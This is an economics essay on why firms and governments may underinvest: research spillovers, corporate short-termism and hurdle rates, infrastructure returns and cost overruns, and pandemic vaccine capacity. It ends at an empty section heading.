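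A tax credit avoids high prices by paying part of the cost of research. By a rough calculation, closing the gap would take a further subsidy of 62 per cent, or about three-quarters on the later figures from Lucking et al. This assumes that spillovers stay in proportion to private returns, so that society always gets 55 cents when the firm gets 21. A firm that pays only 38 per cent of the cost will accept projects with a private return as low as 8 per cent, instead of 21. The least profitable of those projects then has a social return of 21 per cent, equal to the firm's own return after the subsidy. The regular federal credit pays 20 per cent, and only on spending above a base amount, so current tax policy clearly covers a small part of the gap.

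Credits also leave the choice of project to firms, which will still prefer research whose benefits they can keep. Governments can direct grants to research with larger spillovers. Kyle Myers and Lauren Lanahan studied the US Department of Energy's research grants to small businesses by comparing firms in states that topped up the grants with firms in states that did not. According to the Innovation Growth Lab's summary, they found that for every patent a recipient produced, others produced three more, and that recipients captured only 25 to 50 per cent of the value. Medical research also has spillovers. An extra $10 million for the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, led to 2.7 additional patents by private firms, half of them for diseases other than the one the money was meant for.

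Public money for research mostly doesn't seem to replace private money. If it did, it would achieve less. Fieldhouse and Mertens found that companies spent slightly more on research after civilian research budgets rose. They also report on a 2023 study of federal funding cuts at 22 American universities, where private funders stepped in but the work changed. The affected researchers published less, started fewer high-tech companies, and took out more patents that others rarely cited.

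A harder objection is that if the supply of scientists is fixed, a bigger research budget mostly just raises their pay. This problem is serious when funding rises suddenly, but less so when it rises slowly. In *Science and Innovation*, Jones (2021) therefore proposes combining more funding with more training and more skilled immigration. He notes that children who grow up around inventors are more likely to become inventors, which suggests that plenty of talent goes unused. He estimates that permanently doubling total public and private research spending could raise yearly growth in American income per person by half a percentage point.

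American federal research spending has fallen from over 1.8 per cent of national income in the mid-1960s to about 0.75 per cent now. Total spending hasn't fallen, because companies have made up the difference. AEI's *Federal R&D Funding Is Even More Valuable Than Washington Thinks* (2025) puts the total at just under 3 per cent of national income during the space race, with two-thirds from government, and at over 3 per cent today, with the shares reversed. But companies spend mostly on development, and they have less reason than the government to pay for research whose benefits spill over to others. Much of the federal decline was in defence and space, though, and for defence, at least, it's uncertain how much productivity the country lost.

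Research is politically easy to cut when Congress wants to reduce a deficit, because the benefits are years away and hard to see, and few voters notice a cancelled grant. In the three most recent rounds of deficit reduction that Fieldhouse and Mertens examined, research accounted for more than a quarter of the spending cuts. Most of those cuts fell on defence research, though, and Congress usually raised civilian research budgets at the same time. The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026, which Congress can change or reject, broke with that pattern. *How Reducing Federal R&D Reduces GDP Growth* (2025), from ITIF, a think tank that favours more research spending, reports that the proposal would cut research by as much as half at some agencies and that some reductions had already begun by September 2025.

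Congress can also authorise research spending without providing the money. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 authorised large increases for civilian research agencies, but the yearly budgets soon fell short of them. Fieldhouse and Mertens estimated that providing the full amount would raise productivity by 0.2 to 0.4 per cent after seven years or more. At the peak, the extra output in a single year would exceed $40 billion, more than the whole programme would cost over a decade. This forecast depends on their own high estimate of the return to new spending, but even if the gains were a quarter as large, the research would pay for itself within several years.

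Legislators have had little official help in weighing such choices. *Estimating the Economic and Budgetary Effects of Research Investments* (Gullo, Page and colleagues) found that many federal agencies model research like any other investment, such as a building. In July 2026 the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates the cost of proposed laws, published a more detailed method in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D* (Campbell, Nelson and colleagues, 2026). The standard cost estimate for a bill still leaves out the effect of research on growth, so a cut to a research budget appears only as a saving.

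## Testing whether firms and investors look far enough ahead

The case for more research funding rests mainly on benefits that go to people who did not pay for the research. But a firm may also turn down a project that would benefit the firm itself, because the money comes late. Economists call this short-termism. Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, argued in Project Syndicate's *Is Stock-Market Short-Termism Really Behind Climate Change?* that people often confuse these two problems. A company that pours waste into a river and never pays for the damage would keep doing so however far ahead its managers looked, because the company itself would never gain from stopping.

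Suppose a project costs $100 million today and pays the firm $400 million in 15 years, a return of about 9.7 per cent a year. The firm's cost of capital, meaning the return its shareholders and lenders could get elsewhere at the same risk, is 8 per cent. At that rate the payment is worth $126 million today, so the firm should go ahead. But most large firms approve a project only if it clears a hurdle rate, a minimum yearly return they choose themselves. At a hurdle rate of 12 per cent, the firm values the payment at only $73 million and turns the project down.

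### Managers who watch the share price

The usual defence of the stock market is that share prices already reflect future profits, so a manager who cancels a good project will see the price fall. This holds even if every shareholder plans to sell next month. *Shareholder Trading Practices and Corporate Investment Horizons* explains that traders can profit from a long project without waiting for it to pay off. The economist Michael Jensen concluded that managers become short-sighted when they care too little about the share price.

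That defence assumes that investors know about the project. Stein (1989), in *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms*, asked what happens when they don't. A company might assign more staff to existing clients to keep them loyal, or keep prices low for a few years to win customers. Both are investments, but in the accounts they look like high costs or weak sales.

In Stein's model, a firm's yearly profit has a lasting part, which drifts up and down over time, and a temporary part, which is luck. Investors see only the total. When profit rises, they sensibly infer that some of the rise will last, and the share price goes up. A manager can therefore raise the price by cutting investment that outsiders can't see, though this reduces next year's profit by more than it adds to this year's. Investors know that managers do this, so they subtract the usual inflation from reported profits and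 value the firm correctly. But a manager who stopped would not benefit, because investors would still subtract the same amount and so undervalue the firm. Stein compared this to the prisoner's dilemma. Everyone would be better off if managers didn't inflate profits and investors trusted the reported figures, but that trust would give each manager a reason to inflate them.

The manager keeps cutting until the return on the last project cut reaches a rate *h*, given by

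1 + *h* = (1 + *r*) / (1 − *π*) × (1 + *π* × *α* / *r*)

Here *r* is the cost of capital, and *π* (pi) is the share of the manager's stake that will be sold at today's price, perhaps because of a takeover. *α* (alpha), between 0 and 1, is the fraction of a rise in profit that investors expect to last. An extra dollar of profit raises their profit forecast for every future year by *α* dollars, which raises the share price by *α* / *r*. If *r* is 8 per cent and *α* is 0.5, the price rises by $6.25.

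If *π* is zero, *h* equals the cost of capital and the manager cuts nothing worthwhile. With *π* at half of one per cent, *h* is 11.9 per cent, high enough that the manager rejects the 15-year project if investors can't see it. With *π* at 5 per cent, *h* is 49 per cent. These values of *π* and *α* are made up for illustration. No ordinary firm announces a hurdle rate as high as 49 per cent, but the formula applies only to hidden spending, which seldom goes through a formal approval process. So the model implies that short-termism will affect small, hard-to-see items more than new factories.

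Stein's model takes as given that managers care about today's share price. *The short-termism trap*, a more recent paper by Dow, Han and Sangiorgi, explains why a firm might choose short projects to please investors. Firms benefit when well-informed traders, such as hedge funds, study them closely, because the share price then becomes a better guide to how well the managers are doing, and the owners can base the managers' pay on it. But these traders usually have to show results quickly, so they prefer firms whose projects pay off soon. A firm can attract more of them by choosing shorter projects. The number of informed traders is limited, so other firms lose some of theirs and shorten their own projects to win them back. In the end, each firm has about as many informed traders as before but worse projects. In their model, this loss can cancel the whole benefit of being listed on a stock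 market, but they did not estimate how close real markets come to that outcome.

*The Inefficient Markets Hypothesis* (Hellwig, 2026) assumes only that share prices overreact to news. Shareholders who expect to sell may then invest too much at first, hoping for an inflated price, and later close a sound business because the price has fallen too low. Total investment is still too low in the model, but individual firms make mistakes in both directions. A test designed only to detect firms that invest too little could miss those that invest too much.

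### Surveys and hurdle rates

In a survey published in 2005, John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shiva Rajgopal asked more than 400 financial executives about these pressures. Terry (2023) reports in *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* that around 90 per cent felt pressure to meet short-term profit targets. Almost half said they would rather reject a worthwhile project than miss analysts' profit forecast. Roe thinks such answers make the problem sound larger than it is. He cites a survey in which 78 per cent of executives said they would give up some of their firm's value for steadier profits, but most of them only a little, and just 2 per cent a lot. We can learn from such surveys that the temptation exists, but not how much investment their firms gave up.

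Hurdle rates are easier to measure. On regular conference calls with analysts, managers of listed companies sometimes mention the return they require from a project and their estimated cost of capital. For *Corporate Discount Rates*, Gormsen and Huber (2025) and their research assistants read 74,000 paragraphs from calls between 2002 and 2021. They recorded a hurdle rate only if a manager stated it as a rule for choosing projects. An earlier version of the paper (Gormsen and Huber, 2023) gives the example of the software company Intuit, which put its cost of capital at 9 to 9.5 per cent and its hurdle rate at 15 per cent.

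The average hurdle rate was 15.7 per cent, while firms' average estimate of their own cost of capital was 8.4 per cent. More than half of that gap seems to arise because many firms leave head-office costs out of a project's expected profits and raise the hurdle rate to compensate. In the 15 per cent of observations where Gormsen and Huber could be sure that the firm had counted all these costs, the average hurdle rate was 11.5 per cent, though the small share makes this figure less certain than the others. *Firms' Discount Rates and Investment* (Gormsen and Huber, 2025), a later summary, puts the average gap at 3 percentage points. The 8 and 12 per cent in the example are therefore close to what firms report.

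A 12 per cent hurdle applies to short projects too, and would rule out one that returns 9.7 per cent after a year, but it reduces the value of later payoffs more. Another $100 million project might pay $136 million after one year. At 8 per cent, its payoff and that of the 15-year project are both worth $126 million today. At 12 per cent, the one-year payoff is still worth $121 million, well above the project's cost, while the 15-year payoff is worth only $73 million. A firm that doesn't mind waiting can still end up with too few long projects because it sets one high hurdle for everything.

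Firms are also slow to change their hurdle rates. A change in the cost of capital has almost no effect on hurdle rates in under two years, and a fall of one percentage point lowers them by about a quarter of a point over three to four years. Capital became much cheaper after 2002, so the average gap between American firms' hurdle rates and their cost of capital widened from 3 points to 5 by 2020. When a firm's gap grew by one point, its investment rate over the next year was 0.8 points lower. By 2019 American firms had accumulated about 20 per cent less capital than standard theory predicts from their share prices, and Gormsen and Huber found that the widening gap was large enough to account for most of this shortfall.

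These are correlations, and worsening prospects might lead a firm both to raise its hurdle rate and to invest less. Gormsen and Huber allowed for this by controlling for analysts' profit forecasts, and the link remained. But they explain the widening gap by market power and the need to restrain executives, which have little to do with time. Many managers told analysts that a stable hurdle rate stops executives from spending shareholders' money on expansion for its own sake. As capital became cheaper, firms with more market power let their gaps grow. Firms with little market power kept theirs about the same, presumably because competitors would otherwise have taken the projects they turned down.

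### What share prices reveal

Investors might be impatient even if managers are not. *The short long*, by Davies and Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England, looked for impatience in British and American share prices. It found that investors valued profits 5 years away as if they were 8 or more years away, and profits 10 years away as if they were 16 or more. Investors gave almost no value to profits more than 30 years away.

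At a discount rate of 8 per cent, $100 due in 10 years is worth $46 today, and $100 due in 16 years is worth $29. Multiplying every delay by 1.6 has the same effect as discounting at about 13 per cent. If the same multiple applied to the 15-year project, investors would value its $400 million payoff at $63 million, less than the firm with the 12 per cent hurdle would.

However, a reward for risk would look the same. An economist who thinks distant profits are safer than investors believe them to be will conclude that investors discount them too heavily. An economist who assumes that investors expected larger profits than they did will reach the same conclusion. Economists can't separate impatience from these errors using share prices alone, because nobody directly observes what investors expected.

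Other economists point to companies that investors value highly despite low earnings. Jensen's example was Genentech, a biotechnology company whose share price was high while it was investing heavily and losing money. *Corporate Myopia* (December 2025), a blog post from the CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, reported that American shares cost 42.5 times yearly earnings on average, and Tesla's 280 times, partly because of optimism about AI. It concluded that investors who pay for more than 40 years of earnings can't be thinking mainly about the next quarter.

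If investors expect profits to grow by 20 per cent a year, the first 12 years of profits would cover a price of 42.5 times earnings, so such a price does not mean that they are looking 42 years ahead. Stein had also answered the argument about start-ups by pointing out that investors learn little from the current profits of a company whose main product does not exist yet. For such a company, *α* is close to zero and managers gain little by inflating profits. With the figures used earlier, *h* falls from 11.9 per cent to 8.5 per cent. A money manager told Stein that analysts joke about ignoring a start-up's earnings until it starts making money. High prices for young companies therefore don't show that mature companies are free from pressure.

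Share prices also tend to rise when companies announce that they will invest more, which Jensen took as evidence that managers have no reason to hold back on investment. Stein pointed out that prices would also rise if managers were holding back. If managers approve only projects that return at least 12 per cent, each new project is worth more to shareholders, and the share price should rise more than it would if they also approved projects that return 9 per cent.

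A more direct test compares firms whose projects have different lengths. Dessaint, Foucault and Frésard (2022), in *The Horizon of Investors' Information and Corporate Investment*, searched regulatory filings for phrases such as "5-year strategic plan" and found planning horizons for 3,925 firms, which they averaged by industry. The overall average was 4.45 years, and horizons were longest in utilities, mining, steel and shipbuilding. For each year, they also measured how well analysts' forecasts predicted profits, both up to two years ahead and beyond.

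If investors can't judge distant profits, a long project does little for today's share price, so managers who care about that price have less reason to invest in one. Better long-range forecasts should therefore raise investment most in industries with long projects, and Dessaint and his co-authors found that they did. The effect was stronger where managers had more reason to care about the current price, such as a takeover threat. It mostly disappeared where companies told investors about their investment plans, as Stein's model would predict.

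Forecast quality in this test varies by year but is the same for all firms, so something else that changed in the same years could have caused the result. That is less likely because companies with divisions in several industries shifted money towards the divisions with longer projects when long-range forecasts improved. A change that affected the whole company cannot explain this shift, since the comparison is between divisions of the same company in the same year. This is some of the best evidence that poor information about the distant future holds back long projects. Earlier work by the same economists suggests that the problem has grown, because analysts' short-range forecasts have improved since the early 1980s while their long-range forecasts have got worse. This evidence does not show how much long-term investment is missing.

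### Cancer trials of different lengths

To show that a cancer drug extends lives, a company usually has to follow two groups of patients until their survival differs. That happens fairly soon if the cancer is advanced, but it can take many years if the cancer is at an early stage, and longer still if the drug is meant to prevent cancer. Budish, Roin and Williams, in *Do firms underinvest in long-term research?* (2015), used these differences to test whether companies avoid long projects. They found that private research was distorted away from long trials, and that the value of the years of life at stake appeared to be large. Williams said in Manufacturing Chemist's *Pharma companies 'underinvest' in long-term cancer research, study finds* that companies invest more in drugs that take a short time to complete and less in drugs that take longer.

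Budish and his co-authors named short-termism and the fixed length of patents as two possible causes. A patent generally lasts 20 years from filing, according to *Addressing the challenge of high-priced prescription drugs*, although extensions are possible. A long trial uses up much of that time.

Short patent protection and a high hurdle rate can reduce a project's value by about the same amount, so it is hard to tell which one led a company to reject it. Suppose a drug needs a 14-year trial and would then earn $1 billion a year for as long as it is protected. If protection lasted 16 years from the first sale, a company that discounted at 8 per cent would value these earnings at $3.0 billion when the trial began. If the company instead filed a 20-year patent at the start of the trial, it would have only six protected years of sales, worth $1.6 billion. If it had the full 16 years but used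 a hurdle rate of 12 per cent, it would value the earnings at $1.4 billion. Either change cuts the drug's value roughly in half, so a company that rejected the drug might have done so because of the patent rather than impatience.

Shorter trials would help whether the cause is the patent system or short-termism. Regulators could shorten them by accepting evidence other than survival, such as a change in the tumour, wherever it reliably predicts survival. To separate the two causes, we would need to change patent protection but keep trials the same length. If protection began at approval and companies then invested heavily in drugs for early-stage cancer, that would suggest the patent system had been the main problem. If they still avoided drugs that were profitable at their cost of capital, short-termism would be a better explanation. The United States already gives new drugs some protection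 from the date of approval, but this generally runs alongside the patent and usually lasts only five years, or seven for rare diseases, which is too short for a good test.

*Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs* claims to contradict the cancer-trial study. It found that the trials companies sponsored in the least developed countries were mostly for breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. Apart from lung cancer, these have high survival rates even at a fairly late stage, so one might expect companies to avoid them. But they are also very common, so they offer many potential customers. Comparing early and late stages of the same cancer is a better test of the effect of trial length than comparing common cancers with rarer ones.

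### Other reasons to reject a long project

Risk, like patents, is another reason why a firm without short-sighted managers might turn down a project that looks profitable. In an invented example, a mine costs $100 million to open, and the firm can't get the money back. A year from now, the mine will be worth either $150 million or $80 million, with equal probability. At a discount rate of 8 per cent, opening it now gives an expected profit of about $6 million. Waiting a year and opening it only if it is worth $150 million gives an expected profit of about $23 million. The firm is therefore right to wait, even though it would expect a profit from opening the mine now. Gormsen and Huber found that when risk increased, hurdle rates rose more for firms with irreversible assets, as this reasoning predicts.

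High hurdle rates could also correct for wishful thinking, since people who propose a project tend to exaggerate what it will earn. But that correction alone would leave firms with ordinary returns, and Gormsen and Huber found that firms with higher hurdle rates reported higher returns on their projects. These firms seem to accept only unusually profitable projects, although some of the extra return may be a reward for risk.

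The explanations make different predictions about which projects firms reject and what would change their minds.

| Explanation | Projects that suffer most | What would increase investment |
|---|---|---|
| Short-termism | Late payoffs that investors can't see or judge | Better information about the distant future |
| Risk | Projects that are hard to reverse | Less uncertainty |
| Market power | Any project with a modest return, early or late | More competition |
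| Early patent expiry | Products that need long testing and depend on patents | Protection that begins at the first sale |

All of these explanations may apply to the same long project. The evidence on forecasts fits short-termism well. The widening gap in hurdle rates fits market power better, because it grew most at the firms with the least competition. More patient shareholders would not necessarily close that gap, since a firm with few rivals can earn more by producing less.

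### How much short-termism costs

Roe argues that the evidence for harmful short-termism is mixed and that most studies that detect it find only a small effect. American companies have been investing less in buildings and machinery, but so have companies in countries where the stock market matters less. Corporate research spending in the United States has been growing faster than the economy. When companies buy back their own shares, the shareholders usually reinvest the money elsewhere, and smaller companies raise new money by selling shares. Roe is right that these trends do not suggest the stock market is depriving firms of investment, but research spending could be growing and still be too low. He concedes that different stock-market arrangements might have led to more research spending, but says nobody has shown this.

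One way to test whether firms look far enough ahead is to compare listed companies with private ones, whose managers have no daily share price to watch. John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist did this, and Dessaint and colleagues cite their results as support for the view that stock-market pressure reduces investment. But companies choose whether to list, and those that stay private may differ in other ways. Private owners may also invest too much, since no outsider stops them. Other studies use the dates when executives become free to sell the shares they received as pay. This is a stronger test because companies usually set those dates years in advance. Dessaint and colleagues also cite these results as support for short-termism.

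One popular remedy for short-termism is to stop requiring quarterly reports. Britain and the European Union did this in 2014, and firms did not respond by spending more on equipment or research, according to the CFA Institute post. This is good evidence that the quarterly calendar isn't the main problem, but weaker evidence against short-termism itself, because managers who report every six months still care about the share price and investors still use current profits to predict later ones. The post estimates that listed American firms take about five years on average to recover what they invest, so three extra months should make little difference. It argues that a better remedy would be to lengthen the period over which companies measure executives' performance to set their pay, which is usually one year.

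Terry has made the most complete attempt to estimate the cost to the whole economy. He began by comparing firms whose profits just reached analysts' forecasts with firms that just missed them. Many more firms land slightly above the forecast than slightly below it, which suggests that some adjust their profits to reach it. In data on about 1,500 listed American firms from 1990 to 2018, research spending grew 4.4 percentage points more slowly at the firms that just reached their forecasts. Spending on buildings and equipment showed no clear difference. Accounting rules can explain this, because a firm has to subtract research spending from its profit immediately but spreads the cost of a factory over many years. Cancelling a factory therefore does little for this year's profit.

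Executives have personal reasons to meet the forecast. Those whose firms narrowly met it earned 3.6 per cent more than those whose firms narrowly missed it, and were less likely to leave the following year.

Creative accounting might produce part of this pattern. *short termism*, an essay on the website LessWrong, argues that a firm which reaches its target by adjusting its books is gaming a measure, not trading future profit for present profit. Terry looked at patents because they are harder to manipulate. Over the next four years, growth in new patents was 23 per cent lower at the firms that just met their forecasts, so at least some of the cuts appear to be real. Terry warns that this comparison does not measure the effect of meeting a target, but he treats it as a sign that some firms cut research to meet their forecasts.

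To estimate the effect on the whole economy, Terry built a model in which managers like large research budgets because they enjoy running bigger firms. Left alone, they would spend more on research than is good for shareholders. Boards use profit targets to restrain them, which raises the average firm's value by about 1 per cent. But some of the research that firms cut would have benefited other firms and customers. Terry estimated that losing this research slows growth by 0.05 percentage points a year and lowers people's welfare by about 1 per cent. In an earlier draft, *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2017), Terry estimated the loss of growth at 0.1 points, so the result depends a good deal on the model's design.

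On this account, shareholders gain from the pressure on managers, and most of the damage falls on everyone else, who lose some of the spillover benefits of research. If managers do not in fact overspend on research, the pressure would hurt shareholders too, as in Stein's model, and the total loss could be larger. Terry's estimate also leaves out most of the hidden investment that worried Stein, such as low prices that would have won customers over several years, because it doesn't appear separately in any accounts.

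A loss of 0.05 points a year is about a tenth of the half-point that Jones expected the United States to gain from doubling its research spending. Even on Terry's earlier, larger estimate, the loss would be only a fifth of that gain. If these figures are roughly right, an economy would still have most of its research shortfall even if its stock market investors were perfectly patient.

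## Assessing infrastructure and preparation for rare events

Even perfectly patient investors would have trouble making money from a bridge. Nearly all the cost comes before the bridge opens, and each extra car then costs almost nothing. A toll high enough to repay the builders keeps away some drivers who would have benefited, much as a patent keeps away some users of an invention. Competition would be an expensive solution, because a second bridge would mostly duplicate the first. So a government usually has to limit the toll, and investors have to trust it not to lower the limit after the bridge is built.

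Some of the benefit of a toll bridge goes to people who never pay the toll, such as landowners on the far bank. A road or power line needs an unbroken strip of land, so one landowner or local council can hold up the whole route. Governments can compel owners to sell and can issue permits, but either can take years.

Spare capacity also earns little until a crisis comes. Texas power plants earned money mainly by selling electricity, so the state tried to solve this problem by letting the wholesale price rise in a shortage to as much as $9,000 per megawatt-hour, more than 200 times its usual level. In February 2021 a winter storm froze power plants and gas wells, and more than four million homes lost electricity. The price stayed at the limit for about four days, long enough for a plant that kept running to earn over $800,000 per megawatt of capacity. Yet many owners had not protected their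 equipment against the cold, although federal regulators had recommended it after a similar freeze in 2011. Some may have thought another such storm too unlikely. Owners also had reason to doubt that politicians would tolerate such prices for long, and the state did lower the limit to $5,000 within a year. It also made protection against cold compulsory.

### What elections reward

Governments can pay for what markets neglect, but politicians also have short time horizons. In a 2009 study, Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American presidential votes with federal spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief, but not for spending on preparation. Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage.

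Goldstein and Salib, in *Liberalism Forever*, are more optimistic about elections. They rely on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and three colleagues set out in 2003. The selectorate is everyone with a say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the part of it whose support the leader needs to stay in power. This coalition is about half the voters in a democracy, but may be a few hundred officers and officials in a dictatorship.

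Suppose a leader has $1 billion and can either hand it out to supporters or build a power grid worth $300 to each of 20 million people. A dictator who needs 1,000 supporters can give each of them $1 million, which they will prefer to the grid. An elected leader who needs 10 million supporters can give each of them only $100, so the grid buys more loyalty for the same money.

But this example assumes that supporters benefit from the grid before they next choose a leader. If the grid took ten years to build and the next election were in two, $100 in cash might win more votes. Elected leaders can therefore have good reason to provide public goods and still neglect the slow or invisible ones. The evidence for the theory is also weaker than its logic. Kevin Clarke and Randall Stone repeated the original statistical tests in 2008 and found that most of the apparent effects of coalition size disappeared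 once they controlled properly for democracy.

### Judging a single project

Cost-benefit analysis adds up a project's gains and losses relative to what would happen without it. The result depends heavily on forecasts, which for large projects tend to be wrong in the same direction.

Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues collected data on 258 transport projects in 20 countries and compared each project's final cost with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. Nearly nine in ten cost more than forecast. The average overrun was about 45 per cent for railways, 34 per cent for bridges and tunnels, and 20 per cent for roads, and estimates had not improved in 70 years. In a later study they found new railways carried about half the passengers forecast, while traffic on new roads was on average slightly higher than forecast.

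Suppose a railway is forecast to cost $1 billion and produce $1.5 billion in benefits. With the average overrun and half the forecast passengers, it would cost $1.45 billion and produce about $750 million, returning 52 cents per dollar instead of $1.50. Some critics object that Flyvbjerg measures overruns from too early a point, because planners often add valuable stations or safety features after the decision to build. That may excuse part of the extra cost, but it can't explain the shortfall in passengers.

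Flyvbjerg's remedy was to base forecasts on the record of similar projects. British guidance from 2004 called for adding 40 per cent to the cost estimate for a new railway to have an even chance of staying within budget, and 57 per cent for a four-in-five chance. Without such a correction, the projects with the most exaggerated forecasts look best and get funded. A larger budget would then pay for more bad projects as well as good ones.

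Politicians also like to count the jobs a project will create as a benefit, but the wages are part of its cost. The jobs are a gain only if the workers would otherwise have had nothing useful to do, as in a deep recession, and large projects rarely start in time to help in one. Ramey's review of the evidence, *The Macroeconomic Consequences of Infrastructure Investment*, describes Christoph Boehm's estimates for a group of rich countries. In the short run, an extra dollar of government investment added almost nothing to output, partly because it displaced private investment, while an extra dollar of government consumption, such as spending on salaries, added about 80 cents.

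Few people notice maintenance until it stops. The World Bank estimated in 1994 that African governments could have avoided $45 billion of road reconstruction over the previous decade by spending $12 billion on timely repairs. A cost-benefit analysis that assumes proper upkeep will overstate the benefits of a new road if the government has a history of letting roads decay.

### The return on public capital

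To judge whether a country invests enough overall, economists estimate how much output rises when public capital (roads, grids, schools and other public assets) increases and private inputs stay constant. In 1989, David Aschauer estimated an elasticity of 0.39 for the United States, meaning that 1% more public capital would raise output by 0.39%. He argued that cuts in infrastructure spending had caused the slowdown in productivity since the 1970s.

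In Ramey's model, public capital loses about 4 per cent of its value to wear each year and society discounts the future at 4 per cent a year, so an extra dollar of capital is worthwhile if it adds at least about 8 cents a year to output. If the government invests 3.5 per cent of national income, as in the United States in 2019, the stock of public capital settles at about 0.9 of a year's output. Dividing the elasticity by this ratio gives the yearly gain from an extra dollar, as with government research.

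| Estimate | Elasticity | Extra output per year from one more dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Aschauer, 1989 | 0.39 | 43 cents |
| Long-run average of 68 studies | 0.12 | 13 cents |
| Needed to break even | 0.07 | 8 cents |
| Bouakez and colleagues, 2017 | 0.065 | 7 cents |

The main objection to Aschauer's figure is that rich and growing economies build more roads, so part of the correlation reflects the effect of output on infrastructure. Ramey showed how large the resulting bias can be by simulating an economy in which the true elasticity was 0.05 and the government responded sensibly to new technology. A simple regression on the simulated data gave 0.64. Hafedh Bouakez and two colleagues had estimated 0.065 after controlling for research and education, which also raise productivity. When Ramey removed those controls, the estimate rose to 0.33, close to Aschauer's. But public investment may lead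 to more research and schooling, so controlling for both probably removes some of its real effect. Ramey therefore considers 0.065 a likely lower bound.

The average of 0.12 comes from a 2014 review by Pedro Bom and Jenny Ligthart. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that favours more public spending, found the same return in a different way. Its paper *The potential macroeconomic benefits from increasing infrastructure investment* reviewed dozens of studies, and their median estimate was that $100 of infrastructure adds $13 to private output.

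The average return over several decades may overstate the return on the next project. John Fernald found that industries which depend on vehicles gained the most when the United States built its interstate highways, which is good evidence that the roads caused the gain. But he warned that a second network would not benefit the economy as much as the first had.

Estimates for Britain are just as uncertain, though the latest one looks very precise. Bejarano Carbó, Caswell and Millard (2026), in *Public investment and supply*, fitted a model of the whole economy to British data from 1971 to 2017. They put the elasticity at 0.112, with a range of only 0.111 to 0.113, and concluded that public investment should be about 6 per cent of output, compared with an actual average of 3.5 per cent. But in their model a higher elasticity has nearly the same effect on the data as larger random swings in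 public investment, so it is hard to tell the two apart from the data. They call 6 per cent a reasonable upper bound. When two other economists fitted a similar model to American data, their preferred estimate was zero.

The evidence therefore suggests that the United States and Britain invest somewhat too little, but the case is much weaker than for research. A moderate change in the elasticity would reverse this conclusion.

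The price a government pays for each road or tunnel may matter more than its total spending. The first part of New York's Second Avenue Subway cost about $1.5 billion per kilometre. The Transit Costs Project at New York University estimated that this was 8 to 12 times a benchmark based on cheaper cities. The causes it identified included oversized stations, overstaffing and heavy use of consultants. Such comparisons have to allow for wages and for how much of a line runs underground, but waste could still account for much of an eightfold gap. Leah Brooks and Zachary Liscow found that the real cost of building a mile of US interstate highway more than tripled between the 1960s and the 1980s, and that labour and material prices did not explain the rise. Halving construction costs would double the return on every future project.

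### Vaccine factories

Building a vaccine factory before anyone knows whether the vaccine works is a form of insurance. Much of the money is lost if the vaccine fails, but people get protection months sooner if it succeeds. In *Expanding capacity for vaccines against Covid-19 and future pandemics*, Athey, Castillo and colleagues (2022) illustrate the benefit with a pandemic that costs the world $1 trillion a month. If a factory takes three months to build, building it during the trials instead of afterward ends the pandemic three months earlier and saves $3 trillion.

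Their detailed estimates are close to this. With capacity for 3 billion courses a year, building early was worth $3.0 trillion, or about $1,000 per course of yearly capacity. Doubling that capacity would have been worth another $2.6 trillion, or about $870 per course of added yearly capacity.

The related research assumed that the capacity to make one course of vaccine a year costs about $10. If buyers had to fund five factories to get one they could use, because most vaccine candidates fail, the cost would be $50 for a benefit of $870. Even if competition for bioreactors and glass vials had made capacity ten times as expensive, the $500 cost would have been less than the benefit. The estimate of the benefit is less certain, because it depends on how quickly vaccination would have reduced the harm, and new variants later made the vaccines less effective at stopping transmission. However,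 a quarter of the estimated benefit would still be more than four times the $50 cost.

Early in 2021, Castillo, Ahuja and colleagues calculated the value of adding capacity to make another billion vaccine courses a year (*Market design to accelerate COVID-19 vaccine supply*, 2021). This value depended on how much capacity already existed and how soon the new capacity would be ready.

| Existing capacity, courses per year | Value if ready in April 2021 | Value if ready in July 2021 |
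|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | $1,940 billion | $1,273 billion |
| 3 billion | $989 billion | $576 billion |
| 4 billion | $540 billion | $257 billion |

Manufacturers had little reason to pay for this speed themselves. A firm with a contract to vaccinate a billion people at $40 each earns $40 billion whether it takes a month or a year, but doing it in a month requires twelve times the capacity. Penalties for late delivery helped little. AstraZeneca delivered only a third of the 300 million doses it owed the European Union (EU) by the agreed date. The EU asked a court for 10 euros per dose for each day of delay, but the judge relaxed the deadlines and capped the penalty at 10 euros per dose in total. Athey and her co-authors recommend that governments buy capacity instead of doses and pay most of the building cost in advance.

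The American programme, Operation Warp Speed, did some of this. It spent $18 billion on six vaccine candidates, while the best programme in the model that Athey and her co-authors describe would have spent more than three times as much on 27 candidates. In Marginal Revolution's *Market Design to Accelerate Vaccine Supply* (2021), one of the economists who had advised governments to spend more compared roughly $20 billion for vaccines with trillions in fiscal support. But the model leaves out limits that a real agency faces. Glennerster and colleagues cite an account that attributes the smaller portfolio to how many candidates officials could manage at once, and they note that only a limited number of large trials can run at the same time.

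Spending before a pandemic brings less benefit per dollar, because nobody knows when one will come. In *Calculating the Costs and Benefits of Advance Preparations for Future Pandemics*, Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2023) estimated that the chance of a pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 is about 1 per cent a year, and that the expected loss from all future pandemics is $712 billion a year. They proposed spending $60 billion on factories and supplies, then $5 billion a year on upkeep, to provide enough capacity to vaccinate 70 per cent of the world within six months. They estimated the net gain at more than $500 billion.

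A cruder calculation gives a more cautious estimate. At their discount rate of 4 per cent, $5 billion a year forever is worth $125 billion today, so the whole programme costs $185 billion. It would prevent about $539 billion of losses and save $32 billion of emergency spending, a return of roughly three dollars for each dollar spent. That is far below the return on extra capacity during COVID-19, but the programme would still be a good investment, even if expected losses were half as large, as they are in about the most optimistic scenarios.

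Countries have some reason to let others pay for vaccine factories, since a country with its own factories competes less for everyone else's vaccines. But this can't fully explain inaction. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan estimated that the United States would gain $61 billion, or $183 per person, by preparing alone. For a country that rich, at least, a more likely reason is that voters don't reward preparation.

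### Waiting for electricity in Texas

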